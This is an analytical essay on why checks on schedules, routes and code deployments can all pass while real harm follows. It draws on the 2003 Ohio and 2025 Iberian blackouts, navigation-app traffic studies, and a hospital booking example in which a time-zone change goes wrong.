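The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's final report on the 2003 blackout, *August 14th Blackout*, begins by explaining how dispatch works. Grids store very little electricity, so power plants must generate it as customers use it. Operators schedule the plants to meet expected demand, typically hour by hour, and automatic controls make small corrections in between. The frequency of the alternating current, normally 60 cycles per second in North America, rises when the plants generate too much and falls when they generate too little. Large deviations can damage turbines, and at very low frequencies automatic equipment disconnects blocks of customers to save the rest of the grid.

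A schedule sets how much each plant should produce, but not how much power each line carries. Current divides among all the paths between plants and customers, and more of it flows along the paths that offer less opposition. So an operator who wants less power on one line usually has to change the output of several plants. Software calculates the flow on each line from the planned output of all the plants and compares it with the line's *rating*, the most it may carry.

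Power lines have ratings that limit their current because current heats the conductor. A hot conductor expands and sags towards the ground, and if it comes too close to a tree, current jumps across the gap. Protective relays detect the short circuit and disconnect the line, which engineers call a trip. On a summer day a conductor can go from 60°C on a morning with average wind to 100°C in hot, still air. A normal rating keeps the conductor below a chosen temperature, such as 90°C, and an emergency rating may allow 100°C for a limited period. The rating in the dispatch software therefore represents a temperature limit, and so a height above the ground that is safe only if nothing tall is underneath.

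Voltage has limits too. If it falls too low, it can collapse across a region, and if it rises too high, it can break through insulation. Operators control it largely with *reactive power*, the energy that builds up the electric and magnetic fields in equipment. Supplying reactive power raises voltage, and absorbing it lowers voltage. Heavily loaded lines absorb reactive power and lightly loaded lines produce it, so voltage tends to rise when the lines carry little power.

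The most important rule concerns failures. Under the *N-1 criterion*, operators must run the grid so that it would survive the loss of any one line or plant, including the most important one. If F(l, k, p) is the flow on line l under schedule p after element k fails, and r(l) is the line's emergency rating, the rule for line loads is

|F(l, k, p)| ≤ r(l) for every remaining line l and every single failure k

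Checking the condition above for a grid with 1,000 lines and plants takes up to about a million comparisons, which is easy for a computer. Similar conditions apply to voltage and stability. After a failure, operators have at most 30 minutes to return the grid to a state in which it could survive the next one.

The check needs only the schedule, a list of the equipment in service, and a table of stored numbers, so nobody has to look at a line. It is an interface-level invariant that includes a model of the network, and it protects against far more than obvious errors. A grid that can survive its worst single failure can also survive the lesser ones, and the task force counts this practice among the reasons large blackouts are rare.

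### Two lines to a city

Suppose two identical lines, each rated at 1,000 megawatts (MW), bring 900 MW to a city that has no other supply. Each carries 450 MW. If one trips, the other carries all 900 MW, which is within its rating, so the schedule satisfies the N-1 criterion.

Now suppose trees have grown under both lines, so that either would touch a branch if it carried more than 800 MW. The schedule and ratings are unchanged, so the check still passes. When one line trips, the other has to carry all 900 MW, so it heats up, sags into a tree and trips too, and the city loses power. Years of normal operation would not have revealed the problem, because each line carries only 450 MW when both are in service.

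An operator who suspects this might know only that the true limit is between 600 and 1,000 MW. The table shows what happens to the city after one line fails.

| Power sent to the city | True limit 1,000 MW | True limit 800 MW | True limit 600 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 MW | Supplied | Dark | Dark |
| 700 MW | Supplied | Supplied | Dark |
| 600 MW | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied |

The highest sound cap is 600 MW, because any higher cap would fail in at least one scenario the operator considers possible. This is 40% below the rated capacity. If the true limit is 1,000 MW, the operator gives up 400 MW unnecessarily, but cannot tell this from the schedule.

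An operator who accepts some risk can use a higher cap. If every limit between 600 and 1,000 MW is equally likely, losing one line has a 75% chance of blacking out the city at 900 MW, 25% at 700 MW and 5% at 620 MW. These percentages are accurate only if those limits are equally likely, which depends on the trees near the lines.

A cautious cap can also hurt people. If the cap is 600 MW and demand is 900 MW, the operator would have to leave a third of the demand unserved whenever demand is that high, to avoid cutting off the whole city on the rare occasion when a line fails. This is the same choice between a certain small cut and a possible large one as in the earlier example of the 10,000 homes. A city with its own power plant could supply the missing 300 MW itself, but if that plant's electricity costs £50 more per megawatt-hour, this would cost an extra £15,000 for each hour of high demand.

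Measuring the clearance is probably cheaper. If a crew walks the route and establishes that the limit is at least 800 MW, the operator can raise the cap by 200 MW immediately. If the crew cuts down the trees, the rating will be accurate again until they grow back.

Real operators also pay for caution. Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, reports that Britain's National Grid spends over £3 billion a year on balancing supply and demand. He argues that operators lack detailed knowledge of how close they are to a blackout, so they keep extra fossil-fuel plants ready even when renewable power is plentiful. Some of that spending would be necessary even with perfect knowledge, so the total is an upper bound on what this lack of knowledge costs.

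### Ohio, 14 August 2003

The blackout that the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force investigated affected about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. The task force's *Interim Report* (2003) puts the lost load at 61,800 MW, and some areas had no power for two days. The blackout began in northern Ohio, in the area of the utility FirstEnergy, where three 345-kilovolt (kV) lines tripped within 36 minutes, each after touching a tree.

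| Line | Time of final trip | Load as a share of emergency rating |
|---|---|---|
| Harding–Chamberlin | 15:05 | 44% |
| Hanna–Juniper | 15:32 | 88% |
| Star–South Canton | 15:41 | 93% |

According to the task force's simulations, the grid satisfied the N-1 criterion until the Harding–Chamberlin line tripped. After that it did not, because losing the Hanna–Juniper line would have pushed another line past its emergency rating. FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed, and its operators did not realise anything was wrong. This lack of information helps explain why nobody stopped the blackout as it developed, but not why the lines tripped. Even operators with perfect information would have had little time, because Hanna–Juniper tripped 26 minutes after Harding–Chamberlin, within the 30 minutes that the rules allowed for recovery.

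The Harding–Chamberlin line is the clearest case. At 44% of its rating, it would have stayed at a safe temperature even in still air, and it would not have sagged excessively. The calculation was correct about temperature and sag, but it assumed the space around the line was clear, and a tree stood there. Investigators measured the conductor at 46 feet 7 inches above the ground. They found 42 feet of a felled tree nearby, with parts already missing and burn marks more than 35 feet up the trunk.

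In the two-line example, the operator could at least be sure of 600 MW out of 1,000. On this line, the safe limit that afternoon was below 44%, and a tall enough tree can short-circuit a line carrying almost no load. The safe load also changed from hour to hour. Star–South Canton first touched a tree at 14:27, while carrying less than 55% of its emergency rating, and went back into service automatically. The contact burned back the branches, so for a while the line could carry more than before.

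FirstEnergy also assumed a wind of 6.3 feet per second when it calculated summer emergency ratings for many of its lines. The task force considered that speed relatively high, and after 15:00 the wind at some places in the Akron area was between 0 and 2 feet per second. The task force nevertheless attributes the three trips to overgrown trees, not excessive sag.

FirstEnergy had procedures for keeping trees away from its lines. It cut back trees along every line on a five-year cycle and inspected each line from the air twice a year. But the notes from the spring 2003 flights listed fewer problems than the notes from the previous two years, and the task force inferred that observers in the air cannot judge the distance between a tree and the line above it. Near the Star–South Canton line, investigators found the stump of a recently removed tree in the middle of the corridor. The tree was fourteen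 years old, so it had survived at least two cutting cycles. The utility's practices were nonetheless within industry norms.

The industry had a precise rule for line loads but no comparable rule for the clearances on which the load limits depended. The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), which set the reliability rules, had no standard for clearing trees or for calculating ratings. The task force recommended enforceable standards for both. In its own report, *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), NERC placed responsibility on the organisations that had to maintain the clearances, not on the trees. In van Lamsweerde's terms, the assumption behind the ratings was partly an expectation, because it depended on people keeping the space beneath the lines clear as well as on the physics of how far a hot line sags.

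Stricter load limits would have helped only in part. The task force simulated disconnecting 500 MW of customer load in the Cleveland–Akron area before the Star–South Canton line tripped for the last time. This lowered the line's load from 91% to 87% of its emergency rating, and disconnecting another 500 MW lowered it to 81%. The investigators doubted that this would have saved the line, because a tree, which the ratings did not account for, had already caused two short circuits on it. They did find that disconnecting customers would have saved Sammis–Star, a line that later overloaded and tripped as power shifted onto it.

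### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

In the largest recent European blackout, more of the relevant rules concerned voltage, and trees were not involved. At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power, and restoring it took up to 16 hours in some regions. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, which published its final report in March 2026. The panel's media briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (ENTSO-E, 2026), calls the event the first of its kind because the voltage was too high instead of too low.

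The mechanism depended on how Spain's wind and solar plants handled reactive power. Most ran at a *fixed power factor*, absorbing reactive power in constant proportion to the power they generated. For example, a solar farm that absorbs 20 units of reactive power while generating 100 MW absorbs only 10 when its output drops to 50 MW, regardless of the voltage. When many such plants reduce their output together, the voltage rises, and the plants don't adjust their reactive power to lower it.

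Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarises the sequence of events in the final report. In the half hour before the collapse, power on the grid oscillated twice. Operators damped the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. From 12:32, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW, and the voltage rose further. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped because of the high voltage and disconnected 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz 19 seconds later, followed by 928 MW across several regions within about two seconds. Every plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for the rest. By 12:33:24 the last link to France had disconnected.

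Many numerical checks would have passed for most of that morning. The trade site Digital Substation reports that the operators' joint calculations had found the grid secure against any single failure. By 12:32 the oscillations had died down, and the voltage was below 420 kV, the upper limit for 400 kV networks in most of Europe. Spain's limit was 435 kV. The renewable plants were also following Spanish regulations when they ran at a fixed power factor.

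A numerical threshold can miss a dangerous event. *Informe final sobre el apagón*, a post on the blog gruizlegal (2026), reproduces the part of the final report on the blackout that classifies the incident on a European scale. The scale counts high voltage as a violation only after more than 30 seconds. Voltage in Spain was more than 10% above its nominal value for 16 seconds, which helped to trip the generators but did not count as a violation. The earlier oscillations did not meet any of the scale's criteria either. The scale is meant for classifying incidents, and nobody relied on it to prevent a blackout, but an automatic monitor that used the same threshold would have reported no voltage problem until the grid had collapsed.

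The parties disagree about how normal the morning was. In its *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), the Electric Power Research Institute found that voltages at several places rose into the emergency range, and it counted more than a hundred manual switching actions. The Spanish power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for that review. The grid operator Red Eléctrica (2025) attributes the blackout to a series of circumstances that together went far beyond the N-1 criterion. Each side has an interest in the answer, since the companies own generators and Red Eléctrica was responsible for controlling the grid.

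Some participants did break rules. Power Magazine reports that several large conventional generators reached the required level of reactive power less than 75% of the time and faced no financial penalty for falling short. According to Digital Substation, at least ten of the trips did not comply with the applicable requirements. But a dispatch program that checked its own schedule would have detected none of these breaches, because they occurred in other companies' equipment.

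Three assumptions about that equipment failed:

- *Generators hold the voltage steady.* The renewable plants could not respond to voltage, and some conventional plants responded too weakly. Operators also had devices called shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, but they switched them by hand. Only about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest. As pv magazine reports, the operators could not see in real time how far the supply of reactive power fell short of the need.
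- *Generators stay connected while the voltage is within limits.* Spain allowed up to 435 kV, but generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. A grid at 434 kV could thus be within its limit and one kilovolt away from losing power plants. Some plants disconnected even earlier than the rules allowed, and many rooftop solar systems, which operators could neither see nor control, disconnected too.
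- *Failures come one at a time.* The N-1 formula removes one element and then calculates the flows as if everything else kept running. In Spain, the loss of the Granada transformer made the next loss more likely, and so on.

The 2003 task force had already warned that several failures in one area are likely to depend on one another, and that planning studies should anticipate them. Extending the rule to every pair of failures would not be enough, because the Spanish cascade involved dozens of plants in a chain. Planners would need a model of how plants react to voltage.

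A better invariant on the schedule might still have helped. EPRI found that the schedule for 28 April included fewer voltage-controlling generators than on any other day of 2025, and that nobody had replaced one unit that became unavailable the night before. A minimum number of such units is easy to check from a schedule, and Red Eléctrica's development plan for 2021–2026 says that a minimum must always be in service, though EPRI could not tell whether the operator met it. According to Power Magazine, the panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. But the number of scheduled units is a good measure of reserves only if the units deliver what the rules require, and several did not.

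Two smaller European incidents from the same year show what the standard limits can and cannot catch. ENTSO-E (2026) concluded that the 18 May blackout in North Macedonia resulted from operating the grid above the defined limit of 420 kV. The limit itself was right, so enforcing it would have addressed the cause directly. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) describes how a broken wire tripped a 400 kV line, generation dropped unexpectedly in one part of the grid a couple of minutes later, and overloads then grew. The N-1 criterion covers the line trip, but a second event within a couple of minutes leaves operators almost no time to prepare for it.

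### What AI systems for the grid have to respect

Software has calculated power flows and tested possible failures for decades, and in many control rooms repeats the analysis every five or ten minutes. People still make the decisions, with help from automatic systems that follow fixed rules. Dalrymple argues that a purpose-built AI system could do much more, for example by tracking weather and demand together and deciding when to charge and discharge batteries.

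Britain expects to connect millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries in homes and local networks over the next decade, and small changes in when they run could provide as much flexibility as several large power plants. One central program could not calculate and communicate instructions for them all, so researchers use *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, in which many programs learn by trial and error to coordinate, each making decisions for its own devices. The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding* reports that system operators and the firms that pool such devices have not adopted the method, because it offers no safety guarantees.

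The Oxford team behind SAGEflex (Safeguarded AI Agents for Grid-Edge Flexibility) plans to develop rigorous safety specifications, a series of test problems of increasing scale and complexity, and a software platform for training and comparing learning programs. It is one of nine teams that ARIA funded to apply its Safeguarded AI programme to real systems, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*. ARIA has since turned the programme towards software and hardware.

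PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, the project's own page, lists two results from 2026. One is GradMAP, a training method that coordinates large populations of devices while accounting for network constraints and uncertainty. The other demonstrates that an AI data centre could help stabilise the grid's frequency by using a learned controller to limit its processors' power from moment to moment. Both are research results, and neither puts an AI system in charge of a public grid.

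Both kinds of system would rely on the assumptions that failed in Spain. Network constraints are limits on quantities such as line loads and voltages, and how well a program stays within them depends partly on how the devices behave. Suppose 70,000 home batteries each feed 5 kW into the grid, and all of them switch off when the voltage passes a certain level. The grid would lose 350 MW at once, about as much as the Spanish grid lost near Granada. This could happen even if the schedule kept every line within its rating, and the program would need the batteries' protection settings to avoid it.

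A sensible rule for the data centre is to use less power whenever the frequency falls, because that brings demand back into line with generation. During the Iberian collapse, the frequency fell and automatic equipment disconnected customers as designed, but this could not stop the cascade. EPRI adds that such disconnections can make high voltage worse. A controller that follows a frequency rule can therefore worsen a voltage problem that the rule does not cover.

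Dalrymple's essay contains a similar gap. He suggests that experts could turn safety requirements into equations, such as keeping the voltage above a certain level and always having a certain number of minutes of backup power. On 28 April, the rising voltage would have satisfied the first requirement until the grid collapsed. The essay appeared in June 2025, long before the panel's findings, and the requirement was only an illustration. An upper limit is easy to add, but the example shows how readily people write down the danger they already know. The defence plans in Spain and Portugal had the same bias, since their designers were mainly worried about a shortage of generation.

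Besides a fixed list of limits, Dalrymple's proposal would require an AI system to prove that its actions keep every safety variable within bounds. He states that the guarantee holds only where the grid matches the mathematical model.

The two lines to the city show what such a proof would and would not cover. Suppose the city now has a plant of its own, and a small neural network decides how much power to import. Its input is the demand forecast d, between 500 and 1,200 MW, and its output is

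x = 0.9d − 0.8 · max(0, d − 900)

Neural networks often consist of many terms of the form max(0, …), each of which switches from one straight line to another. Here there are two cases. Up to a forecast of 900 MW, the import rises by 0.9 MW for each extra megawatt of demand and reaches 810 MW. Above that, it rises by only 0.1 MW per megawatt and reaches 840 MW at the top of the range. The import therefore never exceeds 840 MW for any forecast in the range, including untested ones. If one line fails, the other carries at most 840 MW, which is below its 1,000 MW rating.

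Proofs for real networks are harder because each additional term can double the number of cases. Ten terms give up to 1,024 cases and a hundred can give more than 10³⁰, so a prover has to rule out large groups of cases together. An operator could instead enforce the same limit without a proof by adding a simple gate after the network to block any import above 1,000 MW. But if the gate blocks a schedule, the city has to wait for another one. The proof shows that the gate would never need to act.

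If trees have lowered the true limit to 800 MW, the proof for 1,000 MW is still correct. But the network imports more than 800 MW whenever the forecast exceeds about 889 MW, and losing one line would then black out the part of the city that depends on imports. Trying the proof again with 800 MW would fail and expose the danger, but someone would first have to find out that the limit had changed. The network's weights contain no information about that.

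An error in a line's stored rating matters more for an AI dispatcher than for the operators it would assist, because much of the dispatcher's value comes from using capacity that they leave idle. The best schedule usually runs up against a limit because it uses as much cheap power as possible. An operator who keeps a line at 70% of its rating is protected if that rating is 20% too high, even if she doesn't know about the error. A program that raises the line to 99% of its stored rating removes that protection, so part of the money it saves has to be spent on inspecting the line more often.

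## Route guidance: harm from the sum of acceptable outputs

A dispatch program issues one schedule for the whole grid, so a checker can calculate the combined effect of all the plants before any of them responds. A navigation service, however, answers one driver at a time, and even if each answer is good, many drivers following the same advice can cause harm together. Much of that harm falls on people who don't use the service, such as residents of a street that fills with cars or a patient whose ambulance is stuck in the traffic.

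The obvious invariants for a route concern only that route:

- *Connected*: each road segment starts where the last one ended.
- *Legal*: the route never uses a closed road or goes the wrong way down a one-way street.
- *Fastest*: no other route would get this driver there sooner.

A program can check from a stored map that a route is connected and legal. To check that it is the fastest, the program also needs a travel time for every road, which depends on where everyone else is driving. In the best case for the invariants, the service knows these times exactly and every route it issues satisfies all three conditions.

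### Braess's paradox

In 1968 Dietrich Braess discovered that adding a road to a network can slow everybody down, even though each driver takes the fastest route available. In the standard example, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End, either through A or through B. Each route has a narrow road, which takes T/100 minutes when T drivers use it, and a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. The narrow road comes first on the route through A and last on the route through B.

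The drivers split evenly. With 2,000 on each route, everyone's journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes, and nobody gains by switching.

Now the city opens a link from A to B that takes practically no time to cross, so a driver can use both narrow roads and avoid both wide ones. The first driver to try it needs about 40 minutes and saves 25, so others follow. Suppose 2,500 drivers use the link while 1,500 keep to the old route through B. The link route now takes 25 + 40 = 65 minutes, the same as the journey took before the link opened. The 1,500 who didn't change their route need 45 + 40 = 85 minutes, 20 more than before. They move to the link too, and with all 4,000 drivers on it the journey takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes.

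At that point a driver who avoids the link needs 40 + 45 = 85 minutes, so the link is the fastest choice for each driver. All three invariants hold for all 4,000 routes. Yet each driver's trip takes 15 minutes longer than it did before the link was added, a total of 1,000 hours each time they all make the trip.

Each route down the narrow road delays any other driver only slightly. If one driver avoided the road, he would lose five minutes, and the other 3,999 drivers would each save 0.6 seconds. Their savings would total about 40 minutes, eight times his loss, but checking one route at a time would show a delay of only 0.6 seconds per person, so every route would pass.

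Whether the link does harm at all depends on how many people are driving.

| Drivers | Minutes each without the link | Minutes each if all use the link |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 55 | 40 |
| 3,000 | 60 | 60 |
| 4,000 | 65 | 80 |

Suppose a service has 2,000 users on this trip and sends all of them over the link. If nobody else is on the road, this saves each of them 15 minutes. If a rival service is sending another 2,000 drivers the same way, those routes help add 15 minutes to everyone's trip. As with line 7, the same commands are harmless in one situation and harmful in another. Accurate travel times would let a checker tell the two cases apart, since each narrow road takes 20 minutes in the first and 40 in the second. But to conclude that the link is doing harm, the checker would have to calculate how long the trip would take if the drivers spread out, which requires knowing how each road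 slows down as cars join it.

### What navigation services do to traffic

The evidence on real cities is mixed. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome. They estimated trips from GPS data, requested routes from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and TomTom, and varied the share of drivers who followed a service's advice from 0 to 100 percent. The other drivers took the fastest route with random deviations, to imitate imperfect knowledge.

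When everyone followed the advice, drivers used 12–14% fewer road segments in Florence, 10–14% fewer in Rome and 4–7% fewer in Milan. In heavy traffic, carbon dioxide emissions fell as the first drivers adopted a service, but the benefit often shrank as more joined. In Rome, emissions with Bing Maps ended up as much as 9.1% higher than with no advice. In Milan, Google Maps and TomTom still cut emissions by 19–22% when everybody used them. Cornacchia and colleagues suggest that the cities differed because the extra traffic in Rome went onto roads that were already busy. A TomTom option that looks for fuel-saving routes followed much the same pattern, so replacing "fastest" with "greenest" in the list of invariants would not solve the problem.

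The extra traffic in these simulations went to motorways and main roads, whose share of emissions rose from 18% to 36% in Florence and from 10% to 26% in Milan. This is only weak evidence against the common complaint that apps flood residential streets, because the simulated services used typical traffic conditions, not live ones. They therefore didn't offer the detours around new jams that residents tend to complain about.

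Boing Boing's *GPS routing increases city throughput by shifting traffic jams onto residential streets* (2018) describes a model from the University of California, Berkeley, in which drivers leave congested highways for smaller roads. Total driving time falls, but the jams move into neighbourhoods. Traffic counts from London are consistent with this. According to City Monitor, traffic on the city's minor roads grew from 6.6 billion vehicle miles in 2009 to 10.4 billion in 2019, while motorway traffic hardly changed. However, both navigation apps and home deliveries spread during that decade, so the counts cannot confirm the model.

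Rerouting can also help residents. *Who Breathes the Detour* (2026) used linked models to simulate traffic, exhaust emissions and the spread of fumes in the Swiss village of Schattdorf on a July evening. Without rerouting, nitrogen dioxide around the houses was highest in a cluster of streets in the south-west. Rerouting 5% of vehicles every six minutes removed most of this hotspot. Rerouting 10% or 15% had no further effect, because the vehicles with a faster alternative had already switched. This is a single run for one village, which the researchers chose because it has several parallel streets. Rerouting can change little in a village with one main road.

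These studies measure road use, driving time and pollution, but none reports how long an ambulance takes to arrive. Ambulance delays need not grow in proportion to traffic. Suppose the junction at the end of a side street lets through 300 cars an hour. No lasting queue forms if 290 arrive each hour, but if 360 arrive, the queue grows by 60 cars an hour. At six metres per car, it fills a 300-metre street in 50 minutes. Nothing can then get past, even though the route of the car that blocked the street looks just like the routes of the cars before it.

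In September 2026, residents of three villages in Perthshire, Scotland, could not leave home because Google Maps wrongly showed the A9, a main road, as closed and sent drivers down a single-track country road (Loupia, 2026, *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes*). Correcting the map data fixes that error. But if the A9 really had been closed, the same detour could have been correct for each driver, and the villagers would have been just as stuck.

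### A trial in ten cities

Google Research has tested whether routing drivers with the whole network in mind improves traffic. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes the experiment, which ran for six months in ten large US cities. In each city, the researchers selected about 100 congested road segments and changed the Google Maps algorithm to favor other routes with similar travel times and road types. The changed algorithm ran on some days and the ordinary one on others.

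The researchers switched the whole city at once instead of picking individual trips at random, because a comparison between individual drivers would miss much of the effect. Drivers share roads, so a driver whose route stays the same still benefits when others leave the queue ahead of him. Cornacchia and colleagues report the same difficulty in their simulations.

The change altered under 2% of trips. Speeds on the selected segments rose by about 2%, and fuel consumption rates there fell by 0.5–1%. Across all roads that gained or lost traffic, speeds rose by about 0.35%, or 0.5% at the busiest times. In cities such as Los Angeles, where the researchers targeted highways, speeds on the targeted roads rose by about 4.6%, according to an SFGATE article quoted in Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026).

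These gains are small compared with those in some simulations. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) cites work in which routing close to the social optimum cut the time lost in congestion by up to 30%. The two figures measure different things, and a simulation can reassign far more drivers than Google did. Alexandre Bayen, a co-author of the trial, told SFGATE that there was a reason to stay small, because if rerouting worked too well, more people would start driving and fill the roads again. A calculation that treats the number of drivers as fixed would therefore overstate the benefit of a large intervention.

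The trial is good evidence that a service can reduce congestion by giving some drivers a route other than the one it would normally choose. It is weaker evidence about side effects. In Atlanta, traffic moved from the central highway to many roads around the edge of the region. Arora and Kreidieh report that these roads kept up good speeds with more cars on them. That matters to drivers, but residents might care more about noise or whether a child can cross the road.

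### Capping a street

A stronger invariant could limit the total number of users sent down a street instead of checking each route separately. For the side street with the 300-car junction, the limit might be 300 users an hour. A checker needs only a counter for each street, so this is still an interface-level invariant. It would stop the service from overloading the street by itself, which none of the three original invariants does.

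Whether a cap of 300 cars an hour is low enough depends on the street's other traffic, which includes residents, drivers without an app and customers of other services. If the street can take 300 cars an hour and this other traffic varies between 50 and 200, the highest cap that always prevents overload is 100. When other traffic is only 50, the service then turns away 150 drivers an hour whom the street could have taken. If three services each adopt a cap of 300, they can together send 900 cars an hour without any of them exceeding it.

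The capacity figure may be wrong too. A van parked near the junction could halve the actual capacity for an hour. The service also counts the routes it issues rather than the cars that arrive. Some drivers ignore the advice, and others set off late and reach the street all at once.

Services could pool their counts in a shared record, where each reserves a place on the street before issuing a route, much like the purchasing agents that Zhou and Zhang describe. The record would include drivers routed by rival services but not drivers who use none. Sensors in the road would count everyone, and Techdirt's *Why Navigation Apps, Working Properly, Can Make Traffic Flows Worse* (2019) lists them among the equipment that cities already use to manage traffic. Feeding those counts to the checker would add the missing information to the trace, as the permit did for line 7, and let the service use a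 higher cap on quiet days.

A cap also assumes that other roads have room for the cars it turns away. Grid operators have the same problem when they limit one line, but they control the power plants' output and can calculate the flow on every other line. No navigation service controls all the cars, and drivers choose their own routes. If an accident closes the main road and the only side street has reached its cap, the service must either exceed the cap or leave drivers in the queue.

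A French decree of August 2022 asks navigation services to strive to avoid "massive use" of secondary roads that were not designed for heavy traffic. No single route can amount to massive use, so the rule concerns the combined effect of many routes, but the decree gives no number that a checker could test. Local traffic authorities may classify a road as secondary, and the classification goes into a national map database that services must take into account. The duty does not apply during certain events on the main network, including accidents, closures and roadworks. This exception avoids stranding drivers, but it removes the protection when residents are most likely to need it.

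Some local officials were disappointed with the rule within a year. In *Circulation routière sur les territoires et assistants de navigation*, a written question to the government published in May 2023, the deputy Potier passed on complaints that services still sent drivers, including those of heavy goods vehicles, past schools and through narrow streets. He gave no traffic counts. The government's reply that October described tools, some still in development, for local authorities to enter their restrictions, so the complaints may partly reflect a system that was not yet running.

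### Whose delay counts

Capping the number of drivers on the link in Braess's example raises a question of fairness even when every number is known. If c drivers use the link and the rest split evenly between the old routes, a trip over the link takes 40 + c/100 minutes and any other trip takes 65 + c/200 minutes.

| Drivers on the link | Minutes for each of them | Minutes for each other driver | Average |
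|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 65 | 65 |
| 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 4,000 | 80 | – | 80 |

Total driving time is lowest with 500 drivers on the link. Compared with closing it, those 500 gain 20 minutes each and the other 3,500 lose two and a half minutes each. If the drivers took turns, each would gain about 19 seconds a trip on average. A planner who cared most about the worst-off driver would close the link. The table leaves out the residents beside the link, and counting them might also favor closing it.

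The best cap also changes with traffic. For N drivers, where N is between 2,250 and 4,500, the best cap is 4,500 − N, which is 1,500 when there are 3,000 drivers and zero when there are 4,500. A cap calculated for the usual rush hour would be wrong on a public holiday.

Any such cap conflicts with the invariant that each user gets the fastest route. With 500 drivers on the link, any one of the other 3,500 could save over 22 minutes by joining them. A driver who notices this may ignore the advice or switch to a rival app. Cornacchia and colleagues assume that commercial services optimise each request separately, because the services cannot enforce or predict whether drivers will comply. Google's trial largely avoided the conflict by offering only alternatives with similar travel times, but this also limits how much such a scheme can achieve.

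In that trial, Google's researchers chose which roads to relieve. Google declined to comment when SFGATE asked whether the company had informed the city authorities or the drivers it rerouted. France gives more of the choice to public authorities, which are accountable to local voters but not to everyone their decisions affect. A town that classifies its streets as secondary protects its own residents but diverts some cars through the next town.

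## Code deployment: when the affected world is other software and its users

Unlike a driver, who can ignore a route, a server runs whatever code it receives. Program text has an exact meaning, and most of what a new version affects is other software, which anyone with the source code could in principle analyse exactly. Code deployment is therefore the most formal of the three domains, and engineers have built more automatic checks for it than for schedules or routes. The machine here is the coding agent and the software that releases its changes. The world includes the programs that exchange messages with the new version, the computers that run it, and the people who rely on those computers.

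### Five checks on one change

Suppose a hospital's booking program sends a patient-transport company the next day's pick-up times every afternoon, in local time. A coding agent tidies up the program and makes it send all times in UTC, the international reference time, but the company's software still reads them as local time. In Britain, local time and UTC are identical in winter and an hour apart in summer. The hospital releases the change in February after running the usual checks.

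| Check | What it requires | Result for this change |
|---|---|---|
| Type check | Every operation receives the kind of data it expects | Pass, because both versions send a time |
| Tests | Chosen inputs give the expected outputs | Pass, because the test bookings are in February |
| Proof of memory safety | The program never reads or writes memory outside the areas it may use | Pass, because the change doesn't affect memory |
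| Staged rollout | The new version reaches more servers only while the first ones report few errors | Pass, because nobody notices anything wrong |
| Automatic rollback | The old version returns once errors exceed a limit | No action, because no program reports an error |

The clocks go forward on the last Sunday in March. The next day, a patient's 10:00 lift to dialysis appears in the transport company's system as 09:00. The driver finds her not ready and leaves, and she misses her treatment.

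Once somebody has thought of this problem, it is easy to require that every time in a message be in local time, and a program can check this from the messages alone. But the rule is right only because the company's software reads the times as local. If the company had switched to UTC the previous autumn, the old version would have caused the missed treatment and the agent's change would have prevented it.

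The first three checks examine the program. Staged rollout and automatic rollback also use reports from the running system, so the trace includes part of the world. A typical rule is that a new version may move from 1% of servers to 10% only after an hour in which at most one request in 1,000 failed. This is an interface-level invariant, and it can stop faults that no engineer predicted.

It does so only if the fault shows up in the measured error rate, appears before the waiting time ends, and affects the first servers as it would affect the rest. The hospital's change did not meet the first two conditions. Rollback also works only if returning to the old version undoes the damage. Even if the hospital had restored the old program on Sunday evening, Monday's wrong pick-up times would have stayed in the transport company's system until somebody sent corrections.

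### Somebody else's database server

A thought experiment from the debate over formal verification involves a program that passes much stronger checks. Its developers have proved that it never overflows its memory, and perhaps that it always behaves exactly as they specified. It normally exchanges messages with other computers, including a stranger's server running an old version of MySQL, a widely used database system. That version has an undiscovered fault, triggered by a particular sequence of individually harmless requests. Because the sequence is unknown, no one can write a rule that forbids it.

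The proof about overflows succeeds because it concerns the program's own memory, which the developers can describe completely. A proof that the program never triggers the fault would need a description of the server and every other system the program might contact. Those descriptions exist, unlike a description of how repair crews treat permits. The server's code determines exactly which requests trigger the fault, and an engineer with the code and the requests could reproduce the failure at will. But the developers don't have a list of the software their program will contact, with all its faults.

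A specification could forbid the program to contact any other computer, but then the program would be useless, as in the paralysis result for line 7. A more practical rule is that the program may send only requests that the MySQL documentation permits. Most software works this way. The rule is sound if every server handles every documented request correctly. This is a domain assumption, and the faulty server makes it false.

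Holding the server's owner responsible for the fault may settle who pays, but it does not help patients if the server holds a pharmacy's prescriptions.

A better reply is to verify the server as well, so that its behaviour is proved rather than assumed. If 1,000 programs share one exact protocol, 1,000 proofs can establish that each of them follows it, and nobody has to examine the 499,500 possible pairs. ARIA's verified-software programme depends on such proofs becoming easy to produce, and they are getting easier. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark says that AI systems had a 68% success rate the year before at proving that existing code meets its specification, and he expects the rate to keep rising.

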